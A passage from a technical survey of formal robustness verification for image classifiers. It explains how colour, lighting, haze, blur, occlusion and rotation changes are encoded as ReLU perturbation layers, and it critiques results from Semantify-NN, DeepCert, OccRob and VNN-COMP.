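| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 − h |

Neighbouring entries agree where they meet, so each column is an unbroken line with corners. Any such line can be built from ReLUs: start with the value and slope at h = 0, and at each corner k add ReLU(h − k) times the change in slope. Red starts flat at 1. Its slope drops to −1 at h = 1, returns to 0 at h = 2, rises to 1 at h = 4 and returns to 0 at h = 5. Doing this for all three channels gives the formulas of Mohapatra and colleagues:

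φ_R = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

φ_G = ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 3) + ReLU(h − 4)

φ_B = ReLU(h − 2) − ReLU(h − 3) − ReLU(h − 5) + ReLU(h − 6)

For the orange pixel, each channel equals 0.5 + 0.6(φ − ½). A shift of 3 units, or half a turn, moves its hue to 3.5. The formulas then give φ_R = 1 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 0, φ_G = 3.5 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and φ_B = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which agrees with the fourth row of the table.

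| Hue shift | New hue | φ_R, φ_G, φ_B | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 (orange) |
| 1 (60 degrees) | 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 (yellow-green) |
| 3 (180 degrees) | 3.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 (blue) |

The complete layer adds the shared shift to each pixel's hue, applies the ReLUs and scales the results. Mohapatra and colleagues place it before the classifier, writing it as a fully connected layer if the classifier is fully connected and as a modified convolution if the classifier is convolutional. The modified convolution's weights differ from position to position because each pixel has its own hue, saturation and lightness.

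The fully connected form grows quickly with image size because, as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen point out, it connects every pixel's hue to every colour value of the output. For 224 by 224 pixel images, it has about 7.6 billion weights and takes over 60 gigabytes of memory. Nearly all of the weights are zero, since a pixel's new colour depends only on its own hue, so they store the layer in a sparse format.

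### The seam at red

The ReLU formulas hold for hues between 0 and 6, but a shift can move a pixel's hue outside this range. Mohapatra and colleagues take the shifted hue modulo 6, so 6.2 becomes 0.2 and −0.5 becomes 5.5. This gives the right colours, but the hue now jumps from 6 to 0 at pure red. If a shift takes a pixel from hue 5.9 to 6.1, its colour hardly changes, but a verifier that bounds the wrapped hue as a separate step must account for values near 6 and values near 0. Any linear bounds have to enclose both, so at the jump they include every colour of the wheel.

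This affects red objects most, because their hues lie on both sides of the seam. A layer can avoid the jump by letting the lines for φ continue past 6 instead of wrapping the hue. For green, which starts to rise again at 6, this means adding ReLU(h − 6) − ReLU(h − 7) and so on. Shifts of up to half a turn in either direction cover one full turn, over which each channel has four corners. Twelve ReLUs per pixel are enough for the three channels, if each starts with the right value and slope for that pixel.

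### Saturation, and pixels that are nearly grey

For a saturation shift ε, the layer of Mohapatra and colleagues computes

R = l + d_R × [ReLU(s + ε) − ReLU(s + ε − 1)], with d_R = (R₀ − l)/s,

where R₀ is the original red value. The bracket keeps the new saturation between 0 and 1, in the same way as pixel clipping in the brightness layer. Between these limits, each channel is exactly linear in ε. For the orange pixel, d_R is 0.5, d_G is 0 and d_B is −0.5. A shift of 0.2 gives red 0.9, green 0.5 and blue 0.1, and a shift of −0.6 gives plain grey.

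Grey pixels have no hue, because the hue formula divides by M − m, which is zero for them. W3C's code sets their hue to "not a number" and their saturation to 0. The hue layer can use any number as their hue, because it multiplies φ by a saturation of zero and grey stays grey. In the saturation layer, however, d_R becomes 0/0, so an implementation has to choose a value for it, and zero is the natural choice.

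The formula is well defined for pixels that are almost grey, but it gives strange results. On the usual scale of 255 levels, a pixel with red 128 and green and blue 127 looks grey. Its saturation is only 0.004, and shifting the saturation by 0.3 turns the pixel into (166, 89, 89), a dull red. If the extra level were in the green channel, the pixel would turn green. So the set that the verifier checks includes images with coloured speckles wherever a grey surface has a little camera noise. Scaling the saturation by a factor c would avoid this, because the formula becomes R = l + c(R₀ − l), which needs no division and keeps nearly grey pixels close to grey.

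### Lightness, and a misprinted formula

For a lightness shift, write l for the new lightness, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Each channel is then l plus a constant times 1 − |2l − 1|. That last factor is a tent: it rises from 0 at black to 1 at l = ½ and falls back to 0 at white. In ReLUs, the tent is

ReLU(2l) − 2 ReLU(2l − 1) + ReLU(2l − 2).

At l = 0 all three terms are 0. At l = ½ the first is 1 and the others are 0. At l = 1 the sum is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0.

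Mohapatra and colleagues instead print 1 − ReLU(2l) + 2 ReLU(2l − 1) − ReLU(2l − 2), which is one minus the correct value. It equals 1 at black and white and 0 halfway between them. With this formula, a lightness shift of zero would turn the orange pixel grey. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because a layer that altered even the unshifted image would be unlikely to produce certified bounds as close to the attack's as theirs are.

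With the correct tent, a lightness shift of 0.2 changes the orange pixel to red 0.88, green 0.7 and blue 0.52, a paler orange. A brightness shift of 0.2 would have added 0.2 to each channel and pushed red to its limit. The two changes differ most for dark pixels. A pixel with red at 1 out of 255 and green and blue at 0 looks black, but its HSL saturation is 1, the maximum. Raising its lightness by 0.24 increases red to about 123 and leaves green and blue at 0, while raising its brightness by 0.24 gives a dark grey.

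### The experiment

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the layers on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Clean accuracy was 60 to 70 percent on CIFAR-10 and 94 to 95 percent on GTSRB. As in the brightness tests, they used 200 test images and one random wrong class for each. They verified fully connected networks with CROWN and convolutional networks with CNN-Cert, a related method.

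The comparison covers four certified bounds. The naive pixel box gives every pixel value the same range, wide enough to cover any effect of the colour change. The weighted pixel box gives each value its own range. The third uses the perturbation layer in a single pass, and the fourth uses the layer and splits the parameter range. A grid search gave the attack bound.

The averages for the largest CIFAR-10 network, which has six fully connected layers and 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, were:

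| Change | Naive box | Weighted box | Layer | Layer and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, in units | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue, in degrees | 0.19 | 1.7 | 20.8 | 58.4 | 87.4 |
| Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The naive box certifies practically nothing, because a hue shift of 0.00316 changes a pixel value by at most 0.8 of one level out of 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

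Giving each pixel value its own range helps by a factor of about nine for hue, but only a little over two for saturation and lightness. Based on the colour formulas, this is probably because a small hue shift typically changes just one of a pixel's three channels, and changes dull pixels very little, so most of the ranges in the weighted box are narrow or empty. In contrast, a lightness shift changes every pixel, and a saturation shift changes nearly grey pixels as much as vivid ones of the same lightness.

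The layer raises the hue bound to 12 times that of the weighted box, and splitting raises it by a further factor of 2.8, for a total of about 35. Mohapatra and colleagues report an improvement of 51 for this row, which fits the attack bound instead of the certified one. For saturation, the layer raises the bound by a factor of about 25 and splitting by another 3.1. For lightness, splitting raises the bound by a factor of 5.2. The layer's own gain there could be anything from about 31 to 94, because the weighted bound of 0.001 has only one significant digit.

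The experiment did not include pixel boxes with splitting, which would have been a fairer comparison. For hue, we can roughly estimate how many pieces each method would need to cover 0.974 units in either direction. The weighted box covers 0.028 units in either direction, so it would take about 35 boxes if all of them could be that wide. The layer would need three pieces as wide as its single-pass range. Both counts are too low, because the margin shrinks as the network gets closer to a wrong answer and the pieces have to shrink with it, but they indicate how much splitting the layer saves.

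The number of pieces the experiment used is less clear. *Semantify-NN*, the code that Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2020) released, includes a sample command for hue on a CIFAR-10 network. The command uses pieces of 0.2 units, or 12 degrees, and a maximum shift of 3 units, which covers the whole wheel. At that width, a proof up to 0.974 in both directions takes about ten pieces.

### Why some gaps close and others stay open

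Dividing each certified bound by the attack bound makes the networks comparable. In the table, the first percentage is for the layer alone and the second is for the layer with splitting.

| Network | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 6 × 2048 | 24 → 67 | 30 → 92 | 18 → 93 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 × 2048 | 26 → 77 | 34 → 94 | 21 → 95 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 5 × 10 | 20 → 91 | 42 → 96 | 26 → 90 |
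| GTSRB, fully connected, 4 × 256 | 32 → 97 | 86 → 98 | 37 → 91 |
| The same, trained on colour-shifted images | 32 → 97 | 92 → 98 | 37 → 91 |

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the colour changes being "fairly linear", and report that a few pieces were enough. This explanation fits saturation and lightness well. Over the whole saturation scale, a channel has at most two corners, at 0 and 1. If an image's pixels stay between them, the image changes linearly with saturation, and linear bounds describe the layer exactly. On the traffic signs, a single pass reached 86 percent of the attack bound, so splitting could add little. The lightness tent adds one corner at ½, which is easy to isolate.

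Changing the hue moves an image around a closed loop with a corner every 60 degrees. A single pass cannot cover much of this loop because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, a verifier with linear bounds that certifies a set of images in one pass also certifies every weighted average of them. Half a turn of hue replaces φ by 1 − φ in every channel, so averaging an image with its half-turned copy sets red, green and blue all to l and gives a grey version of the image. A single pass over shifts from −1.5 to 1.5 units can therefore succeed only if the network also classifies this grey version correctly, although no hue shift of a coloured image produces it.

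Narrower pieces quickly weaken the effect. If a corner lies in the middle of a piece of width w, the linear bounds on that ReLU are off by at most w/4. At a width of 0.2 that is 0.05, and the saturation and lightness factors reduce it further for most pixels. If the hues in a picture are spread evenly, halving the width halves both this error and the number of pixels with a corner inside the piece, so the layer's total error falls to about a quarter.

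The hue layer is therefore an unlikely cause of the 33 percent gap on the largest network. The convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier had the same kind of layer in front of it, and its gap was 9 percent. The traffic-sign networks, which have less than a tenth as many neurons as the largest network, had a gap of 3 percent. Among the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, the one with an extra layer has the wider gap. These results suggest that the bounds become loose mainly inside the large classifiers, though the comparison between the fully connected and convolutional networks also involves two different verifiers. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen make the same point more generally, writing that encoding the dependence between pixels is not enough for deep networks and large ranges.

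The same large network has a gap of only 8 percent for saturation, so something about hue must also matter, probably the length of the path. At the attack bound for saturation, no pixel value has moved by more than 0.17, while a vivid pixel can cross the whole scale before the hue attack succeeds. A certified bound also ends at the first piece that fails. If the margin becomes small at 50 degrees and recovers at 60, the verifier may stop at 50 even though the first wrong answer is at 87.

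Part of each gap may come from the attack, because Mohapatra and colleagues spaced its grid about as coarsely as the pieces. For traffic signs, the average attack bound on hue is already 2.39, and a hue shift cannot usefully exceed 3 units. Many signs therefore probably kept their class at every hue the attack tried, and any of these that were also certified over the full range add nothing to the gap.

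Training on colour-shifted images raised the certified bounds for traffic signs by 4 percent for hue, 5 percent for saturation and 9 percent for lightness. The attack bounds rose by nearly the same amounts, so the network became slightly more robust but no easier to verify.

### What a hue bound covers

How visible a hue change of up to 58 degrees is depends on the starting hue. W3C warns that equal steps of HSL hue look unequal. For example, hues of 220 and 250 degrees are fairly similar blues, while 50 and 80 degrees look very different. HSL lightness does not match perceived lightness either. Pure yellow and pure blue both have an HSL lightness of 50 percent, but yellow looks much lighter, so a half-turn of hue from yellow to blue can make an object look much darker.

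A hue shift is also not a good model of coloured light, because it leaves white and grey surfaces unchanged, while an orange street lamp tints them. A simple model of the lamp multiplies the red, green and blue values by three separate factors. For a fixed image, the output is linear in these factors apart from clipping, so a layer for it would not have to represent the corners of the colour wheel.

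## Uneven lighting, haze, blur and occlusion

In the brightness, contrast and colour layers, each pixel's value changes linearly, or piecewise linearly with a few pieces, as the parameter grows. Uneven lighting and haze behave the same way, so their layers are just as easy to write. Layers for blur and for patches that cover part of the picture are harder to write, because the pixel values follow curves or switch quickly.

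### When the image is linear in its parameters

Suppose the changed image has the form

x + p₁d₁ + … + p_K d_K,

where x is the original image, the p's are the parameters and each d is a fixed picture of the same size. Uniform brightness is the case with one parameter and a d that equals 1 at every pixel. A single affine layer computes the sum exactly, so linear bounds lose nothing before the classifier begins.

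The worst-case formula from the two-pixel example carries over. If the margin's lower bound gives the pixels the weights a, and each p_k may vary by up to r_k in either direction, the worst case lies below the value at the original image by

r₁|a·d₁| + … + r_K|a·d_K|,

where a·d multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel and adds up the products. A parameter costs little when the positive and negative products cancel. The pixel box is the extreme case in which every d has a single nonzero pixel, so nothing can cancel.

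### A lighting field with 16 inputs

A lamp to one side of a scene brightens that side of the photograph more than the other, and many lenses darken the corners. A bias field models these effects by multiplying each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a bias field benchmark proposed by the developers of VeriNet, a verifier from Imperial College London. The benchmark puts a fully connected layer with 16 inputs in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers. Each input may vary by up to ε = 0.06, and each image has its own composite network.

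For the field's formula, Müller and colleagues refer to an earlier paper by the VeriNet team. Sixteen inputs would fit a polynomial of degree three in each direction:

factor(u, v) = sum of c_kl · u^k · v^l, for k and l from 0 to 3,

where u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical position. This polynomial is cubic in the position, but the verifier never varies the position. For a pixel of value x, the new value is the sum of the terms c_kl × (x·u^k·v^l), and everything in the brackets is a constant. The image is therefore linear in the 16 coefficients. Such a layer needs 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 weights, in a composite network with about 363,000 parameters.

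An ε of 0.06 can change a pixel by much more than 6 percent, depending on its position. If u and v run from 0 to 1 and the unchanged image has c₀₀ = 1 and all other coefficients at 0, then only c₀₀ affects the factor at the corner where u and v are 0. The factor there stays between 0.94 and 1.06. At the opposite corner, all 16 terms have full weight, and the factor can range from 0.04 to 1.96. The same ε would describe different lighting in other coordinates, so it is hard to compare with a brightness range.

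Halving all 16 ranges once would give 65,536 pieces, but a verifier can split on the classifier's unstable neurons instead. The three best tools of the 2022 contest, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. All three were entered in the bias-field benchmark, which allowed five minutes per image, but Marabou, the exact solver from the Airbus study, was not. The composite networks have about 45,000 neurons, several times as many as the runway classifier.

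The 2026 contest included harder versions of some of these problems. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same. Ladner and colleagues list 120 original and rewritten problems from the bias-field benchmark and three others. α,β-CROWN and a new verifier called Vibecheck solved all 120, so the best current tools can handle bias fields of this size, at least on the selected images.

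### Haze, and a contrast formula that only looks nonlinear

Haze drains the colour from a scene and lays a pale veil over it. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model a uniform haze of colour C by

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC = x + ε(C − x).

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel has colour C. The fixed picture d is C − x. The result needs no clipping, because an average of two valid pixel values is also valid. If C is grey, haze is the same as a loss of contrast about that grey, with contrast factor 1 − ε, so the Airbus contrast layer would cover it too.

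Paterson and colleagues left the classifier as it was and extended Marabou so that a query can include the haze equation for every pixel. To an exact solver, this is the same problem as a composite network. They ran it on two small networks for speed-limit signs, with clean accuracies of 82 and 85 percent, using 30 images of one sign. A binary search found the smallest haze, and separately the smallest pixel noise, that causes a wrong answer. Four of the images show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

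| Image | Noise, first network | Noise, second network | Haze, first network | Haze, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

For images 4 and 52, the second network withstands more noise but less haze than the first. For image 114, both networks withstand the same amount of noise, but the first withstands twice as much haze. The noise columns would therefore be of little help in choosing a network for foggy roads.

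On the traffic signs, formal verification and plain testing gave the same haze values for all 30 images. For one CIFAR-10 image, however, testing put the breaking point at 0.365, while Marabou found a misclassification at 0.0723. The network misclassified the image from there to at least 0.15, was right again at 0.18, and became permanently wrong only at a higher haze level. The test had also used a binary search, starting at 0.5. The network was presumably wrong there and right at 0.25, so the test never checked below 0.25. A fine grid would have caught this error. The Marabou search cannot miss it in the same way, because each query covers every haze level from zero up to ε.

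Full haze, like a total loss of contrast, makes all images identical, so at most one class can be robust over the whole range. Both of the larger convolutional networks for traffic signs assigned this plain image to the same class, and haze had almost no effect on how they classified images of that sign.

DeepCert also contains a formula for increased contrast,

x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε),

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Paterson and colleagues only tested this change and did not verify it. The division makes it look unsuitable for a linear layer. But with c = 1/(1 − ε), the same formula reads

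x′ = 0.5 + c(x − 0.5),

which is linear in c. The range of ε from 0 to 0.5 becomes a range of c from 1 to 2, and the set of images is identical. For example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.7 at ε = 0.5 and at c = 2. So a nonlinear formula is no obstacle when the images themselves lie on a straight line, since one can choose a parameter that measures the distance along it.

### Why the width of a blur is a bad parameter

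Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a table of weights called a kernel. In a Gaussian blur, the weight at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²)), where σ is the width of the blur, and the weights add up to 1. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the weights, but the weights are not linear in σ.

Reparameterising does not help here, because the kernels lie on a curve. The table shows this for a one-dimensional blur over five pixels. Its last row mixes the narrowest and widest of the three Gaussians in proportions that give the same centre weight as σ = 0.75.

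| Kernel | Centre | Each neighbour | Each outer pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.75 | 0.532 | 0.219 | 0.015 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| Mix of σ = 0.5 (34%) and σ = 1 (66%) | 0.532 | 0.198 | 0.036 |

The mix gives too much weight to the outer pixels and too little to the neighbours, and no other mix of the two gives the weights for σ = 0.75 exactly.

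Mixing two fixed kernels is nevertheless a useful way to define blur. Let y₀ and y₁ be the image after blurring with each kernel. The mix with share t of the second kernel produces

y₀ + t(y₁ − y₀),

which is linear in t. Both blurred images are constants that a program can compute in advance. If the first kernel leaves the image as it is, the formula becomes x + t(y₁ − x), which is the haze formula with a blurred copy of the image in place of the fog colour. Negative values of t sharpen the image, although they then require clipping. Several kernels, for example one for horizontal and one for vertical motion, take one parameter each. Brückner and Lomuscio verify networks against blur through parameterised kernels of this kind.

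A proof for the mix can be extended to Gaussian blur by also allowing for pixel noise. In the five-pixel example, for every σ between 0.5 and 1 there is a mix whose output differs from the Gaussian's by at most about 0.043 at any pixel, so a proof that covers all mixes plus noise of that size also covers all these Gaussians. This much noise would make verification harder, as the runway classifier showed. Splitting the range of σ at 0.72 and using a separate pair of kernels for each part lowers the required noise to about 0.012. The distance between a smooth curve and its chord shrinks roughly with the square of the chord's length, so a few pieces may be enough.

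*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters that replace each pixel with the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 31 blurred versions per filter. Running the classifier on all of them checks robustness to these blurs exactly, but does not cover blurs of intermediate strength.

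Refaeli and colleagues took the opposite approach for their wildfire detector and trained a small network to imitate the blur. Its four inputs are the horizontal and vertical offset of the fire, the spread of the blur and the fire's intensity. The training examples came from the sensor manufacturer's exact formula, which contains operations that verifiers do not handle well. The trained network serves as the perturbation layer. This works for almost any image change, but the proofs apply only to the imitation. Refaeli and colleagues consider its error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. That is plausible for a smooth function of four numbers, but to extend the proofs to the real blur, they would need to prove a limit on the error over the whole parameter range and add it as pixel noise. The same reservation applies to a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, in which a trained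 image generator feeds slanted handwritten digits to a digit classifier.

### A patch that can be anywhere

A sticker on a traffic sign changes few pixels but can change them completely, and it can sit anywhere. Its position is awkward to encode because, as a patch slides across the image, a given pixel keeps its value, quickly takes on the patch's colour, and later returns to its old value. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, built this behaviour from ReLUs. Their perturbation layer is a small network with three hidden layers that takes as input the position and size of a rectangular patch, plus its colour where that can vary.

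Suppose the patch begins at column a and is w columns wide, so it covers the columns from a to a + w − 1. For each column i, the first hidden layer computes two numbers:

before = ReLU(a − i)

after = ReLU(i + 1 − a − w)

The first is positive if the column lies to the left of the patch, and the second if it lies to the right. The second hidden layer turns them into the column's coverage,

column coverage = ReLU(1 − before − after),

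which is 1 inside the patch, 0 at a distance of one pixel or more, and a fraction in between. Rows work the same way. The third hidden layer has one neuron for each pixel:

pixel coverage = ReLU(column coverage + row coverage − 1).

This is 1 only if both the row and the column are fully covered. The output layer then moves each pixel from its old value x towards the patch colour ζ:

x′ = x + pixel coverage × (ζ − x).

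For a fixed image and a fixed colour, ζ − x is a constant weight, so this last step is affine.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the network with a two-by-two-pixel image whose values are 0.4 and 0.6 in the first row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the second. The patch is a single black pixel. The first two rows of the table come from their example, and the third follows from the same formulas.

| Patch at row, column | Coverage of the four pixels | New image |
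|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.55, 0.72 |
| 1.5, 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.55, 0.72 |

In the third row the patch has vanished, although a real black square in that position would cover a quarter of each pixel. Multiplying row and column coverage gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the ReLU gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The ReLU result is never higher than the product and is at most 0.25 lower. With larger patches only the four corner pixels are affected, so the error is small, but it always makes the patch weaker than a real one.

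This shortcut is a bigger problem for patches whose pixels can vary in colour. Guo and colleagues let each covered pixel change by its own amount Δ, up to a limit. A partly covered pixel should change by its coverage times Δ. Their solver, Marabou, does not support the operations for this product, so for positive Δ they compute ReLU(coverage + Δ − 1) instead. With Δ = 0.1, a pixel then changes only if its coverage exceeds 90 percent. Positions between whole pixels therefore add little to what the proofs cover.

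### Where the corners lie

The occlusion network can be larger than the classifier. For 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images of handwritten digits, it has 112 + 56 + 784 = 952 ReLUs, and varying colours add another 1,568. The classifiers in the experiments have between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs.

Most of these ReLUs become stable if the pieces of the position range end at whole pixels. Let a vary between 10 and 11, with a fixed width of 5. Then a − i is never negative for columns up to 10 and never positive from column 11 on, so every "before" neuron is stable. The same holds for the "after" neurons and for the second hidden layer. In the third, only the four corner pixels, whose row and column are both partly covered, have unstable neurons. So on each piece, the pixel values for a patch of fixed colour are linear in its position except at its corners. MNIST needs 27 × 27 = 729 pieces, many more than the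 colour changes needed, but the layer adds little difficulty to each one.

Guo and colleagues also divide the row and column ranges into intervals and send each combination to Marabou as a separate query. Marabou is an exact solver, so in principle it doesn't need this splitting, but without it verification was up to 8 times slower for robust images and up to 24 times slower for the others. They also check the most likely wrong classes first and stop at the first counterexample, which made verification up to 5 times faster. Another passage in their paper attributes the factors of 8 and 24 to this class ordering, probably by mistake.

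### What OccRob proved and how long it took

The first experiment allowed each covered pixel to vary separately. It tested a 600-ReLU network on 30 MNIST images and a 343-ReLU network on GTSRB traffic signs. The table shows how many images Guo and colleagues report as robust for every position of the patch.

| Patch | Change per pixel up to | Digits, of 30 | Traffic signs, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
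| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.4 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |

A change of 0.05 in four pixels is barely visible, yet it makes the traffic-sign network misclassify 8 of 21 images. Verification took two to six minutes on average for robust digits and between 12 and 97 seconds for digits with a counterexample. In the hardest setting for digits, 7 percent of the queries timed out, but all 30 images are still counted as robust or non-robust. Either every timed-out query belongs to an image for which another query found a counterexample, or some images are counted as robust without a complete proof.

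The second experiment used patches of a single colour and compared OccRob with a direct encoding, which hands the solver the occlusion formula and the classifier as one set of constraints. The average times for a 5 × 5 patch, in seconds, were:

| Network | Digits, OccRob | Digits, direct | Signs, OccRob | Signs, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 49 | 270 | 6 | 191 |
| Medium | 113 | 803 | 28 | 419 |
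| Large | 265 | timeout | 119 | timeout |

Over all patch sizes on the small and medium networks, the layer encoding is between 1.4 times as fast as the direct encoding, for a one-pixel patch on the small digit network, and about 31 times as fast. The direct encoding was run in parallel and with a form of splitting, and without them it timed out on almost everything. Even with them, more than 70 percent of its queries on the medium networks timed out, so its times there are probably too low. Both encodings represent the same patches for an exact solver. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of constraints and to Marabou's shortcuts for problems that have the form of a network.

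This comparison omits a simpler method, which is to check every occluded image directly. If a patch has a fixed size and colour and can only sit at whole-pixel positions, a digit image has 784 occluded versions, and a classifier this small can process all of them almost at once. The layer is worth using only for positions between pixels or for colours that vary, and the ReLU shortcut weakens the proofs in these cases. Guo and colleagues note that Mohapatra and colleagues' earlier treatment of occlusion was limited to single-colour patches at whole-pixel positions. Checking every image would have been enough there.

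They also state that verifying robustness to occlusion is NP-complete, even for patches of one colour. They argue that it is hard because it is a special case of a more general NP-complete problem. This does not establish the claim, because special cases of hard problems can be easy.

### A contest benchmark with two inputs

The VNN-COMP benchmark cctsdb_yolo may also concern patches. Its name combines CCTSDB, a Chinese collection of traffic-sign photographs, and YOLO, a family of object detectors. Ladner and colleagues list an effective input dimension of 2 for networks with about 100,000 parameters, so some layer must turn two numbers into an image or part of one. The two numbers could be the row and column of a patch, but the report does not describe the benchmark, so they could also be something else.

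Whatever they encode, the problems are no longer difficult. In the 2024 contest, one tool took about 7.7 seconds on nearly every instance in the run-time list of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), whether the answer was a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each solved all 39 instances. Vibecheck and NNV also did so in 2026. All four tools proved 11 instances and found counterexamples for the other 28, so the benchmark mostly tests how well a tool finds counterexamples.

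## Rotation as a layer

Rotation has a single parameter, the angle θ, yet it is the hardest change that Mohapatra and colleagues wrote as a layer. Rotating an image changes nearly all of its pixels, each following its own curve as θ varies, whereas sliding a patch across an image changes only the pixels at the patch's edges. They had to invent a new way of splitting the range of θ to handle rotation.

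### Where each pixel comes from

Programs usually rotate an image backwards. For each pixel of the new image, they compute the point of the old image that lands there. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (i, j) comes from the point

i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ,  j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ.

For example, in a 30-degree rotation, the pixel at (10, 0) takes its value from the point (8.66, 5) in the old image. There is no pixel at that point, so the program mixes the two nearest ones, at (8, 5) and (9, 5).

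In Semantify-NN, the old pixel at (k, l) receives the weight

max(0, 1 − √((k − i′)² + (l − j′)²)),

which is one minus its distance from the source point, or zero if that distance is more than 1. The layer then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. At most four old pixels have a positive weight at any angle. In the example, (9, 5) gets 0.66 and (8, 5) gets 0.34.

Because the image is fixed, the old pixel values are constants and only the weights depend on θ. The weights contain sines, cosines, a square root and a division, so ReLUs can't reproduce them exactly, although they could for hue. The layer still works because the verifier can handle any function that has linear bounds.

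### Two kinds of rotation

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, had already used the same distance weights in their verifier DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN. Most later work uses bilinear interpolation, which *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes as the typical choice. Bilinear interpolation multiplies a horizontal and a vertical weight:

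max(0, 1 − |k − i′|) × max(0, 1 − |l − j′|).

The two rules agree when the source point lies on a line between two neighbouring pixels and differ a little elsewhere. The table gives the weights for a source point a quarter of a pixel to the right of one pixel and a quarter below it.

| Old pixel | Distance | Distance weight | Bilinear weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.35 | 0.607 | 0.563 |
| To its right | 0.79 | 0.197 | 0.188 |
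| Below it | 0.79 | 0.197 | 0.188 |
| Diagonally opposite | 1.06 | 0 | 0.063 |

At a sharp edge the difference can be larger. Suppose the source point lies halfway between two rows, 0.13 pixels to the right of a black column, and the next column is white. Bilinear interpolation gives 0.13. The distance rule gives 0, because both white pixels are slightly more than one pixel away. For a proof under one rule to hold under the other, a verifier would have to allow for pixel noise of 0.13, and few of the networks in these experiments could be certified with that much noise.

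Papers also differ in how they fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty. Mohapatra and colleagues repeat the border pixels outwards, and Singh and colleagues fill the corners with black. *TSS* (2020), which certifies classifiers that average their answers over random changes of the input, blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. The choice can affect how many images are certified. For a camera that turns sideways by up to 2.5 degrees, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* certified 34 percent of CIFAR-10 images with black filling and 42 percent with repeated border pixels. Certified angles from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

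### A weight that is almost always zero

As θ grows, the source point for the new pixel at (10, 0) moves along a circle of radius 10 and passes through the old pixel at (8, 6) at 36.9 degrees. That old pixel's weight is zero up to 31.1 degrees, rises to 1 at 36.9 degrees, falls back to zero at 42.6 degrees and stays there for the rest of the turn.

The spike gets narrower towards the edge of the image because the source point moves faster there. At r pixels from the centre, the spike is at most about 115/r degrees wide, or 6 degrees at the corner of a 28-by-28-pixel digit.

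A straight line is a poor bound for such a curve. Over a range from 0 to 60 degrees, the lower line cannot rise above zero, because the weight is zero at both ends. The upper line must be at least 1 where the weight peaks, so its average height over the range is at least 0.81, while the weight itself averages below 0.1.

The errors also add up, because the new pixel depends on many such weights. Suppose the pixel at (10, 0) lies in a white area and θ varies from 0 to 10 degrees. Five old pixels have weights that are positive at some of these angles and zero at others, with maxima of about 1, 0.95, 0.66, 0.11 and 0.05. Separate interval bounds on the weights therefore allow the new pixel any value between 0 and 2.8, although it is exactly 1 at every angle. This is the dependency problem again, because the separate bounds ignore that the weights always add up to 1. Singh and colleagues remove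 the largest errors with a second bound. A weighted average always lies within the range of the values being averaged, so they also compute that range and keep whichever limits are tighter.

### How far one pass gets

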